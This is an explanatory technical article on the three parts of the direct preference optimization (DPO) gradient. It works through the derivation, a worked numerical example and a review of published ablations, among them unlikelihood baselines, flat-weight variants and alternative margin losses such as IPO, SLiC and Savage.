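# The three parts of the DPO gradient and what ablations show about each

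## The DPO gradient and its three parts

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, developers fit a separate reward model to people's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high reward. DPO drops both steps and trains the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, using one loss function. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or one of its variants.

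Training a neural network means computing the gradient of a loss, the direction in parameter space that raises the loss fastest, and stepping the other way. For DPO, this gradient splits exactly into three parts. One raises the probability of the better response, one lowers the probability of the worse response, and the third is a number that scales both pushes for each comparison. The obvious way to study the parts is by ablation, in which researchers remove one part, train again and see how the result changes. Many such ablations have been run, but the three parts are less separate than they look in the formula, and some ablations that sound alike are different experiments.

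### Preference pairs, the reference model and the loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, the response a judge preferred (the chosen response) and the other response (the rejected response). The judge may be a person, though Lambert notes that most popular datasets now use judgments from a strong AI model. Before DPO begins, the model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example responses token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Developers then train one copy of the fine-tuned model and freeze another, called the reference model.

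A language model gives every response a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. That product is tiny for any long response, so practitioners work with its natural logarithm, measured in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. DPO depends on the log-ratio of a response, which is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. A log-ratio of +2 means the response is about 7.4 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model.

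Multiplying the log-ratio by a positive constant β gives the implicit reward of the response. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response is the margin, m. The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(m), with m = β · (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

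The term "reward" comes from the derivation of the loss. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective of the older procedure, which is to maximise reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, so a larger β penalises drift more heavily. The model that maximises this objective has a known form, and solving that form for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption that a judge prefers one response to another with probability σ(difference of their rewards). The prompt-only term cancels in the difference, leaving σ(m), the probability of the preference in the data under the implicit rewards. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

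The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, it doesn't require the chosen response to gain probability relative to the reference model. The loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-ratio falls further.

### Deriving the gradient

The derivation takes two applications of the chain rule. Start with how the loss for one pair changes as the margin changes. The derivative of log σ is σ′/σ, and the logistic function has the convenient property that σ′(m) = σ(m) · (1 − σ(m)). So

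d(loss)/dm = −σ(m) · (1 − σ(m)) / σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m).

Next, see how the margin changes with the model's parameters. The margin contains four log-probabilities, two from the trained model and two from the reference model. The reference model is frozen, so its two are constants and their gradients are zero. Writing π for the trained model and ∇ for the gradient with respect to its parameters,

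∇m = β · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

Multiply the two results and flip the sign, because training steps against the gradient. The update from one pair is

β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

The factor σ(−m) is the weight. The chosen term is the first gradient in the brackets, multiplied by β and the weight. The rejected term is the second gradient with its minus sign, multiplied by the same two factors. Rafailov and colleagues label the formula in a similar way. Others use only two parts. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) separates a weighting term from a direction term, which is the whole bracket. The three-part split is more useful for ablations because an experimenter can drop either gradient in the bracket and keep the other.

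In a stored version of the original paper, Appendix A.4 appears to swap the two responses inside the logistic function, so its last line has σ(m) where the main text has σ(−m). Read literally, that line would put the most weight on pairs that the model already orders correctly, the reverse of what the main text describes. The main text is right. The code in the paper's Appendix B takes chosen minus rejected inside the loss, which leads to σ(−m). Lambert arrives at the same formula as the main text, as do Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*.

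The weight in the gradient depends only on the margin, which measures how the trained model currently ranks the two responses compared with the reference model. Lambert writes that DPO treats every pair with equal weight, but this remark is about the labels and doesn't contradict the formula. A preference pair records which response won, not how clearly it won. A pair with a wrong label therefore tends to get a large weight. Houliston and colleagues make this their main complaint about DPO, since a reasonable model will keep ranking such a pair against its label, and the pair will keep producing strong updates.

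### What the formula implies for ablations

DPO multiplies both terms of its gradient by the same weight, which many related losses do not. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that any loss built from the two log-probabilities gives the same two gradients, each with its own weight, so designing a loss means choosing two weights per pair. CPO, a variant without a reference model, adds a constant to the chosen weight only. SimPO, which also has no reference model, divides each weight by the length of its response. DIL-BCE computes the two weights separately, the chosen one from the chosen log-ratio alone and the rejected one from the rejected log-ratio alone.

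DPO's weight multiplies both terms, so changing it changes the size of a pair's contribution to the update but not its direction. The direction of the whole update can still change, because it is an average over pairs and new weights can let different pairs dominate. The chosen and rejected terms have coefficients of equal size, but their effects can differ because their gradients can differ in length. These gradients also usually point partly the same way, so lowering the probability of the rejected response also pushes down the probability of the chosen one.

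The reference model enters the gradient only through the weight. The derivation treats its log-probabilities as constants, so they drop out of the bracket and remain only in m. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the reference model as a "data weight adjuster" and builds a method on this observation. The method runs DPO (or SimPO) once, then uses the resulting model as the reference for a second run, which trains the original starting model with DPO on the same data. This second run differs from a standard DPO run only in the rule for the weight. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B models, the paper reports average gains of 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 points in win rate on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares responses. It compares each method at its best β and learning rate, so differences in these settings may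 explain some of the gain. The result is still decent evidence that the weight can matter by itself.

Giving every pair the same constant weight also removes the reference model from training, except as the starting point. If an ablation with a constant weight performs worse, that result alone cannot show whether the cause is the missing weighting or the missing reference model. The reference model can be removed while keeping the weighting, however. CPO and SimPO both do this, with a weight that falls as the model comes to favour the chosen response.

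Then there is the starting point. When training begins from the reference model, every log-ratio is zero, every margin is zero, and every pair has weight σ(0) = 0.5. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, write out the first update that follows, which is β/2 times the difference between the average chosen gradient and the average rejected gradient. With a flat weight of 0.5 the first update would be exactly the same. DPO and its flat-weight ablation can come apart only later, as the margins of different pairs spread out. (Pre-DPO is an exception by design, because there the trained model and the reference model differ from the first step.)

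### How quickly the weight departs from one half

For example, with β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, a chosen response with a log-ratio of +2 has an implicit reward of 0.2, and a rejected response with a log-ratio of −3 has an implicit reward of −0.3. The margin is 0.5, so the weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378. If the two log-ratios are swapped, the margin becomes −0.5 and the weight rises to 0.622.

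In the first case, the gap of 5 nats means that training has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of almost 150 toward the preferred one, and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378. In the second case, the odds have shifted just as far toward the rejected response, and the weight is only about 1.65 times as large as in the first. For the weight to fall to 0.05, the margin has to reach log 19, or about 2.94, which at β = 0.1 takes a gap of about 29 nats between the two log-ratios. Over a 300-token response, that is about a tenth of a nat per token, which is quite attainable but takes many updates, so early in training DPO weights all pairs almost equally.

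How long the early phase lasts depends on β. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for one summarization task, where the weight falls to 0.05 once the gap reaches about 6 nats.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the spread of the weights in real runs. They added up the weight each of 1,000 pairs received over training, then computed the top tenth's share of the total. Equal weights would give 10%. After one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, the share was 11.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 11.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. It was 42% and 40% after the second epoch, and 52% and 44% after the third. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, was also at about 11% after one epoch but needed 1,000 epochs to reach 40 to 44%. The number of epochs is only a rough guide to how much the weights have changed, because they change with the log-ratios,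 whose movement also depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. Still, the weights start nearly equal and become strongly concentrated later, which matches the arithmetic.

How much the weight changes during training also depends on the data. Cai and colleagues used DPO to train a 14-billion-parameter model to write code. The chosen responses were correct answers from a stronger model, and the rejected responses were wrong answers whose source they varied. They then measured the average log-ratios at the end of training on 512 fixed prompts. When the rejected responses came from the model that DPO started from, the chosen log-ratio ended at about −7 nats and the rejected one at −16. When they came from a different model with 3 billion parameters, the figures were −10 and −63. With β set to 0.1 for illustration, a pair with the first set of averages would have a weight of about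 0.28, and a pair with the second would have a weight of 0.005. The first run would therefore have stayed fairly close to flat weighting, while the second would have ended with almost no weight on its pairs. For this reason alone, an experiment that flattens the weight could easily show a small effect on one dataset and a large effect on another.

The weight starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1, so it can at most double for a pair that the model gets badly wrong. For a pair that the model has learned thoroughly, it can fall almost to zero. Over a whole run, the weight therefore mostly shrinks updates. With a constant weight, the loss is a constant times the negative margin. This loss is linear and has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it forever by pushing the probability of the rejected response towards zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that their version without the weight degenerated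 into meaningless text on summarization and dialogue.

RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used by default, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so scaling every gradient by the same factor barely changes the steps. Whether a flat weight is 0.5 or 1 should therefore matter less than one would expect. By the same logic, when the weights of all pairs fall together, the steps should shrink less than the weights do. Differences in weight between pairs still affect the steps.

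### Altering the loss and altering the gradient

An experimenter can remove the rejected term in two ways. One is to delete the rejected log-ratio from the loss, which leaves −log σ(β · log-ratio of chosen). This also changes the weight, because the margin inside it no longer contains the rejected response. The other is to keep the loss, compute the weight from both responses as usual, and discard only the rejected term from the gradient.

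In the worked example, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, deleting the rejected log-ratio from the loss gives the chosen term a weight of σ(−0.2) = 0.450. Keeping the log-ratio in the loss but discarding its gradient leaves the weight at 0.378. The difference grows with training. At the averages that Cai and colleagues measured for rejected responses from the 3-billion-parameter model, with β at 0.1, the first method gives a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.005. The second method has nearly stopped training on the chosen response at that point, yet researchers could describe either one as "DPO without the rejected term".

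Milder changes have the same effect. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a factor below 1 inside the loss to soften the push against the rejected response. With a factor of 0.5, the margin in the worked example drops from 0.5 to 0.35 and the weight rises from 0.378 to 0.413. The rejected term's coefficient is then 0.207, instead of the 0.189 that halving the original weight would give. The chosen term also becomes about 9% stronger, although the factor isn't applied to it. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives each token of the rejected response its own factor between 0 and 1, computed once before training. These factors are also inside the loss, so they too change the margin and therefore the weight on the chosen term.

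The stop-gradient operation lets programmers change the gradient alone. It passes a number through unchanged but makes the training software treat it as a constant. Chen and colleagues use it to rebalance the two terms, replacing each log-probability z with k · z + (1 − k) · stop-gradient(z). This expression still equals z, so the loss, the margin and the weight don't change, but the gradient of z is k times as large. They choose k separately for the two responses at each step. Setting k to 0 for the rejected response and 1 for the chosen one would remove the rejected term and leave DPO's formula for the weight intact. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* describes weighted preference optimization, which multiplies the whole DPO loss for each pair by an extra weight. The method applies stop-gradient to this weight because the model could otherwise lower its loss just by shrinking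 the weight.

Altering only the gradient is the cleaner test of a single part, but it has two drawbacks. First, the edited update is generally not the gradient of any loss, so training doesn't reliably reduce any single quantity, and a loss curve from such a run means little. Second, the edit preserves the formula for the weight but not the values the weight takes. Once the rejected term is removed, the margins grow differently than in full DPO from the second update onwards, so the weights differ too. In either kind of ablation, keeping the weights the same after removing a term requires recording them from a full DPO run and replaying them.

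The table sets out the possible ablations for one pair, with w for a weight that still varies and c for a constant.

| Ablation | What remains of the update | Known method |
|---|---|---|
| Flat weight | c · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)] | The unlikelihood baseline of the DPO paper |
| No rejected term | w · ∇ log π(chosen) | SFT on chosen responses with a changing weight for each pair; if the change is to the loss and β = 1, the chosen half of DIL-BCE |
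| No chosen term | −w · ∇ log π(rejected) | If the change is to the loss, negative preference optimization (NPO), up to a constant factor |
| No weight and no rejected term | c · ∇ log π(chosen) | Ordinary SFT on the chosen responses |

NPO is a method for unlearning, in which developers try to make a model stop producing selected text. Editing the loss and editing the gradient give different results only in the two middle rows. In those rows, w is σ(−m) if the gradient is edited. If the loss is edited, w depends only on the log-ratio of the remaining response, and is σ(−β · log-ratio) when that response is the chosen one and σ(β · log-ratio) when it is the rejected one. In the first and last rows, w is constant and both edits give the same result.

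## The original test: removing the weight and training by unlikelihood

The paper that introduced DPO also included the first ablation of its gradient. Rafailov and colleagues write that the weight prevents the model from degenerating. Their evidence is the unlikelihood baseline, which maximises the log-probability of the chosen response minus α times the log-probability of the rejected one, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the baseline is DPO with a constant weight.

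### The sentiment and summarization experiments

In the sentiment task, the model is given the first 2 to 8 tokens of an IMDb film review and must continue it in a positive tone. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier ranked the continuations, which gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total. The same classifier scored the trained models, so the true reward is known in this task.

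The DPO paper judged each model by its average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the responses that the trained model generates. A good method achieves a high reward at a low KL divergence. The 22 runs covered α values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for the unlikelihood baseline, β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO, several settings of PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in the older procedure), and different random seeds for ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The paper evaluated each run every 100 training steps until it converged.

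DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. The paper plots the unlikelihood runs alongside the others but gives no numbers for them in the text.

The appendix includes two of the baseline's summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, sampled at temperature 1.0. Both soon turn into the word "when" repeated dozens of times. Rafailov and colleagues left the baseline out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons because they found its responses generally meaningless.

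The main text of the DPO paper says that the experiments suggest the weighting is important. The appendix attributes the failure to "unconstrained likelihood *minimization*", meaning that nothing limits how far training can push down the rejected response's probability. The second explanation allows for fixes other than DPO's weight, since stopping earlier or penalising drift might also work if the missing limit is the problem.

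### How the margin grows with and without the weight

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) identifies the unbounded part of the loss. REINFORCE, the simplest reinforcement learning update, raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its reward. With a reward of +1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones, it becomes flat-weight training on preference pairs. The paper splits the resulting loss into KL divergences. One measures how badly the trained model predicts the chosen responses, and training can reduce it only to zero. Another measures how badly the model predicts the rejected responses, and it enters the loss with a minus sign, so training increases it without any upper bound.

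The paper also explains why a falling loss is weak evidence of improvement here. For responses with positive rewards, the log-probability objective is a lower bound on the reward the model would really earn, so raising it raises the guaranteed minimum reward. For responses with negative rewards, the objective is an upper bound, so raising it does not guarantee any minimum.

How fast does the margin run away? Take a single pair and write ∇m for the gradient of its margin m. The DPO update is the weight times ∇m. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the margin then grows at a rate equal to the weight times the squared length of ∇m. Assume that this squared length stays constant, and let s be that constant multiplied by training time, so that s measures accumulated training. Then

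dm/ds = weight.

With DPO's weight, σ(−m) = 1/(1 + exp(m)), this becomes (1 + exp(m)) dm = ds. Integrating from a margin of zero gives

m + exp(m) − 1 = s.

With a flat weight of 0.5, the margin is simply s/2.

| Accumulated training s | Margin under DPO | DPO's weight at that point | Margin under a flat weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 | 50 |
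| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 500 |

The two margins hardly differ at first, but DPO's then grows only like the logarithm of s, while the flat-weight margin keeps growing without slowing. At β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for TL;DR, a margin of 4.6 is a gap of about 9 nats between the two log-ratios, and a margin of 50 is a gap of 100 nats. Spread over a 40-token summary, 9 nats shifts the odds by about 25% per token, while 100 nats shifts them by a factor of 12 per token, which seems more than enough to wreck a language model.

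The assumption of a constant gradient length holds exactly when the two responses are single tokens after the same prompt and the model's logits (the scores that it converts into probabilities) are treated as free parameters. The difference between the two log-probabilities is then the difference between two logits, so its gradient stays at +1 for the chosen token, −1 for the rejected token and 0 for all others throughout training. In a real network, thousands of pairs share the same parameters and the gradient lengths change, so the numbers in the table are only illustrative. The real gap between DPO and a flat weight is probably smaller, because RMSprop undoes part of the slowing when all weights fall together.

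DPO's margin also has no upper limit when the labels are consistent. In *Proximal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO drifts too far from the reference model when training passes over the same data repeatedly. They add a KL penalty and a limit on how much each update can change the model, and report less drift on models of up to a billion parameters. Their method keeps the logistic function in the loss, so it doesn't test a flat weight, but their results suggest that DPO's weight does fairly little to limit drift.

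When labels conflict, however, DPO's weight does stop the margin from growing indefinitely. Suppose judges compare the same two responses many times and prefer response A in a share p of the comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) derive in *KTO* that the DPO loss is lowest when the margin in favour of A equals log(p/(1 − p)). If A wins three times out of four, this is log 3, or about 1.1. At that margin, the comparisons A won have a weight of 0.25 and those it lost have a weight of 0.75, so the gradients from the two groups cancel. With a flat weight, the majority's gradient is always larger, so the margin grows without limit, in this example at half the speed it would with unanimous labels.

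### What else the baseline changes

The derivation explains why a flat weight can ruin a model, but it also weakens the case that the weight itself is valuable. The weight doesn't change the direction of a single pair's update, so under gradient flow on that pair, DPO and the flat-weight method follow the same path at different speeds. A flat-weight run stopped at s ≈ 9 would have produced the same model that DPO reaches at s = 100. The same holds for a whole dataset if all pairs share the same weight at each moment, even if that weight falls over time. Any advantage DPO has over stopping a flat-weight run early must therefore come from giving different pairs different weights.

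The summarization result doesn't help to separate these explanations. The appendix shows text from the end of an unlikelihood run but omits α, the number of training steps and samples from earlier checkpoints. The model may have written good summaries for a while and then deteriorated, or it may never have improved. The samples alone show that the final model was useless, but they don't show whether a shorter run, or one with a smaller learning rate, would have competed with DPO.

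Removing the weight also removes the reference model, so the baseline's updates don't account for how far it has moved from its starting point. With a flat weight, β only rescales the updates. This matters for the sentiment sweep, where Rafailov and colleagues scored every method partly by KL divergence. DPO could use β to control drift from the reference model, while the baseline had only α.

What α controls becomes clear from rewriting the baseline's loss:

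−log π(chosen) + α · log π(rejected) = (1 − α) · [−log π(chosen)] + α · [log π(rejected) − log π(chosen)].

The first part is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response, and the second is DPO with a constant weight. At α = 0.05, the loss is 95% ordinary fine-tuning. Only the run at α = 1 removes the weight while keeping DPO's balance between the chosen and rejected terms. A smaller α slows the divergence but doesn't stop it, because the loss still has no minimum.

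The two tasks also differ in ways that could explain why training produced gibberish on only one of them. In the sentiment task, the pairs came from the model that training started from. The TL;DR pairs came from a different model with similar training, so the starting model would not necessarily have written either response. Summarization is also harder. The contrast between the tasks is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the weight.

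### The unlikelihood loss of 2019

Rafailov and colleagues cite Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, as the source of their baseline. The loss in that earlier paper is different, and the difference bears directly on the failure. For each unwanted token with probability p, Welleck and colleagues add the loss

−log(1 − p).

The token-level unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), has a minimum of zero. Its gradient is p/(1 − p) times the gradient of log p. This coefficient is 1 at p = 0.5, about 0.11 at p = 0.1 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so it approaches zero as the token becomes unlikely. In the DPO paper's baseline, the coefficient is α at every value of p.

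The two losses differ even more in their effect on the unwanted token's logit. The 2019 loss pushes this logit down with a strength of p, and the DPO paper's baseline does so with a strength of α · (1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, the strength is 0.01 under the 2019 loss and 0.99 under the baseline with α = 1. The baseline therefore pushes hardest on tokens that are already very unlikely.

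Welleck and colleagues designed their loss to reduce repetition. The unwanted tokens were words that had already occurred in the text, or parts of repeated phrases in the model's own continuations. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and measured what share of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates. With ordinary training and greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, the share was 44.2%. Adding both kinds of unlikelihood training cut it to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's continuations to the old one's in 82% of comparisons that used a different decoding method.

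Unlikelihood training in its original form reduced repetition, while the DPO baseline of the same name produced text that repeats a single word. The two also penalise different tokens, since Welleck and colleagues target particular repeated words and the DPO baseline targets whole responses, most of whose words are fine. The original result therefore doesn't prove that −log(1 − p) would have worked on TL;DR, but it does show that lowering the probability of unwanted text need not break a model if the gradient shrinks as that probability falls.

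### Tuan and Wang's comparison

*A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) tests the 2019 loss on preference pairs and compares it with DPO and ExMATE. ExMATE lowers the average token probability of the rejected response, whereas the DPO paper's baseline lowers the log probability. Neither ExMATE nor the 2019 loss uses a reference model. In both, the chosen term has a constant weight, and the push against the rejected response weakens as that response becomes unlikely.

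Tuan and Wang's gradient analysis looks at single positions in the two responses. Where the tokens differ and the model's predictions are otherwise similar, DPO moves probability from the rejected token to the chosen one and leaves other tokens almost unchanged. It stops raising the chosen token once the rejected response has almost no probability, because the weight then shrinks both terms to almost zero. ExMATE and the 2019 loss keep raising the chosen token and lowering all the others until the chosen token's probability reaches 1. Tuan and Wang add that the gradient of the 2019 loss can explode, and suggest this as one reason such training easily breaks the model's language. That concern seems overstated for a single token. The coefficient p/(1 − p) explodes as p approaches 1, but the gradient of log p with respect to the token's logit shrinks as 1 − p, so their product is p.

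Tuan and Wang trained Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues with preferred and rejected replies. They also trained T5 models for five epochs on CausalDialogue, where the good and bad examples contain the same reply and differ only slightly in the conversation before it. They tuned each method's coefficient over five values from 0.05 to 5, then measured the perplexity of the good replies and "agility", the probability of the good example minus that of the bad one.

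On HH-RLHF, DPO had the highest agility but made perplexity much worse. ExMATE had the lowest perplexity and the second-highest agility, though its gain in agility was small. The 2019 loss behaved much like ordinary fine-tuning and showed no sign of the collapse in the DPO paper. On CausalDialogue, the 2019 loss improved agility but worsened perplexity somewhat, ExMATE improved both, and DPO did badly on both. The CausalDialogue result is weak evidence against DPO, because DPO's derivation assumes two responses to the same prompt, and the method gets little training signal when the responses are identical.

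Both are also poor measures of text quality. Agility compares the probabilities of whole replies, which are tiny (on CausalDialogue, the differences were below 10⁻²⁶), so a few short or highly predictable replies could dominate the average. A model with high perplexity on the chosen replies may still write well, because DPO often makes those replies less likely while improving what the model generates.

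Tuan and Wang asked GPT-4 to compare generated replies. It preferred ExMATE to DPO by 47% to 40% when DPO started from a model without supervised fine-tuning, but preferred DPO by 36% to 32% when DPO came after fine-tuning. They left the 2019 loss out of this comparison. The study supports the appendix's diagnosis more than the main text's claim, because two methods without DPO's weight avoided collapse, and in both the push on the rejected response fades.

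### A flat weight in the KTO experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues report the closest thing to a repeat of the original test in an appendix. Their method, KTO, learns from single responses labeled desirable or undesirable. It subtracts a baseline from each response's implicit reward and passes the result through the logistic function, so a response has less influence once its implicit reward is far from the baseline. In a variant they call "risk-neutral", they replaced the logistic function with a straight line.

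A straight line has a constant slope, so every response has a constant weight. KTO also treats its baseline as a constant when computing gradients, so the reference model drops out of the gradient too. With KTO's default of equal coefficients for both kinds of response, the result is essentially flat-weight DPO. The main difference is that the two responses of a pair don't have to be in the same batch.

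All the methods below trained the same fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The average also includes three benchmarks for general knowledge, coding and multilingual question answering.

| Training | BBH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six benchmarks |
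|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.3 | 39.0 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 52.6 | 53.5 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO without the reference model | 51.6 | 47.5 | 9.7 | 38.8 |
| KTO with a flat weight | 6.1 | 42.0 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

The model trained with the flat weight beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and averaged 34.4 against DPO's 34.5 across the five benchmarks other than BBH, so its output was not general nonsense. But its BBH score fell from 46.3 to 6.1. BBH counts exact matches with the correct answer after the model has written out its reasoning, so the fall could reflect bad reasoning, broken text or answers in the wrong format. An evaluation of chat quality alone would have missed the drop.

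The KTO variant without a reference model helps separate the effects of the fading weight and the reference model, which the DPO paper confounds. This variant keeps a weight that fades and lost only about one point on average, whereas the flat-weight variant lost ten. This suggests that the fading matters more than the reference model. The comparison is imperfect because Ethayarajh and colleagues also raised the coefficient on desirable responses to 1.75 when they removed the reference model. KTO's weight also differs from DPO's.

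They also tried a version of PPO that trains on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B. Most of these matches are weak evidence that a flat weight is enough, because none of the alignment methods improved much on SFT up to 7 billion parameters, which left little gain to match. The match at 13 billion parameters is better evidence.

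The updates in this version of PPO still vary in size, however. PPO multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the reference model. For a token in a rejected response, this ratio falls as the token becomes less likely. The main part of the update stops when the ratio reaches 0.25 for a token in a rejected response, or 4 for one in a chosen response. Ethayarajh and colleagues also included a KL penalty, which they found made training more stable, but they still report instability and sensitivity to settings. Their result shows that constant rewards can work when something else limits the updates, but not which limit was needed.

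No published experiment appears to take the DPO paper's baseline and add only an explicit KL penalty, early stopping or a step size matched to DPO's. Early stopping would be the easiest to try, by comparing flat-weight and DPO checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The usual KL penalty averages over responses that the model generates, so it barely changes when the probability of one rejected response goes to zero, and the flat-weight loss would still have no minimum with the penalty added. The penalty could still prevent gibberish, because repeated words in the model's own output would affect the average.

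An even more precise test would give all pairs in a batch the same weight at each step, equal to the average of their DPO weights. This would remove only the differences in weight between pairs. Training would still slow down roughly as it does in DPO, and the reference model would still influence the pace.

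## Replacing the weight with other functions of the margin

Many functions besides DPO's logistic function and a constant can turn a margin into a weight. Experiments that swap one function for another keep both the chosen and rejected terms and change only how much each pair counts. The collapse under a constant weight suggests that shrinking the weight as the margin grows is useful, but it doesn't show that the weight has to follow DPO's formula.

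### The weight is minus the slope of the loss

The derivation of DPO's gradient works for any loss that is a function f of the margin m, and the update from one pair is

β · [−f′(m)] · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

The weight is therefore −f′(m), minus the slope of the loss at the current margin. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) derives DPO's weight this way from f(m) = −log σ(m). If f is convex, its slope never decreases as the margin grows, so the weight never increases.

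IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a squared loss, which penalises any distance from a target margin. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches its target. The exponential and Savage losses come from older work on classification. The table uses the forms in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), where the target margin is 1.

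| Loss | f(m) | Weight | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | σ(−m) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Squared (IPO) | (m − 1)² | 2(1 − m) | 6 | 2 | −2 | −8 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 below the target, 0 above | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | e^(−m) | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Savage | σ(−m)² | 2σ(−m)²σ(m) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |

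The learning rate can offset a constant factor in the weight, so the useful comparisons are within a row. At large positive margins, the logistic and exponential weights shrink at the same rate and never reach zero. The hinge weight drops to zero at its target. The squared-loss weight turns negative beyond its target, so the update lowers the probability of the chosen response and raises that of the rejected one.

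The losses differ even more on misordered pairs, which have a negative margin. DPO's weight levels off at 1 and the hinge weight stays constant. The squared weight grows linearly, while the exponential weight reaches 148 at a margin of −5, so a few wrong labels could dominate training with the exponential loss. The Savage weight peaks at a margin of about −0.7 and falls towards zero at more negative margins, so badly misordered pairs have little effect on training. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss as convex, but it isn't, because its weight rises and then falls.

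When judges split three to one between two responses, the margin in favour of the more popular one eventually settles at about 1.1 with DPO's logistic loss, 0.5 with the squared loss, 0.55 with the exponential loss and 1 with the hinge loss. If the judges are unanimous, the margin grows without limit with the logistic and exponential losses, but stops at 1 with the squared and hinge losses.

Published versions of these methods differ in ways that affect comparisons. *Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh et al., 2024) writes IPO's weight as 1/(2β) minus the gap between the two log-ratios. This puts the target margin at 1/2, so the version in the table is the same loss with β doubled. *Cal-DPO* (2024) also writes SLiC's hinge loss in terms of this gap. According to *RePO* (2025), SLiC-HF, the form of SLiC for human feedback, compares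 log-probabilities directly and adds a regularization term. Its benchmark scores therefore reflect more than the effect of a hinge weight.

### A comparison of six losses

Tang and colleagues compared the five losses in the table and a sixth, the truncated squared loss, on text summarization. The truncated squared loss equals the squared loss below the target and is zero above it. In their first experiment, an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabeled a public dataset of summary comparisons and also judged the results, so the true preferences were known. They trained T5 models with 110 or 700 million parameters (the appendix gives both figures).

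Tang and colleagues trained with each loss for 20,000 steps, over a range of β values and two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, they measured the KL divergence from the starting model and the win rate against a strong fixed opponent on 256 prompts. For all six losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the model drifted from its starting point. The peaks were similar in height and came at similar KL divergences. They saw a slight advantage for the exponential loss but thought it might not be statistically significant.

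The best β was about 1 for the two squared losses and mostly about 10 for the others. At large fixed values of β, the squared losses also kept the model closer to its starting point. Comparing the losses at a single β would have produced a ranking that largely reflected how far the model drifted under each loss. When β was tuned separately for each loss, there was no clear ranking.

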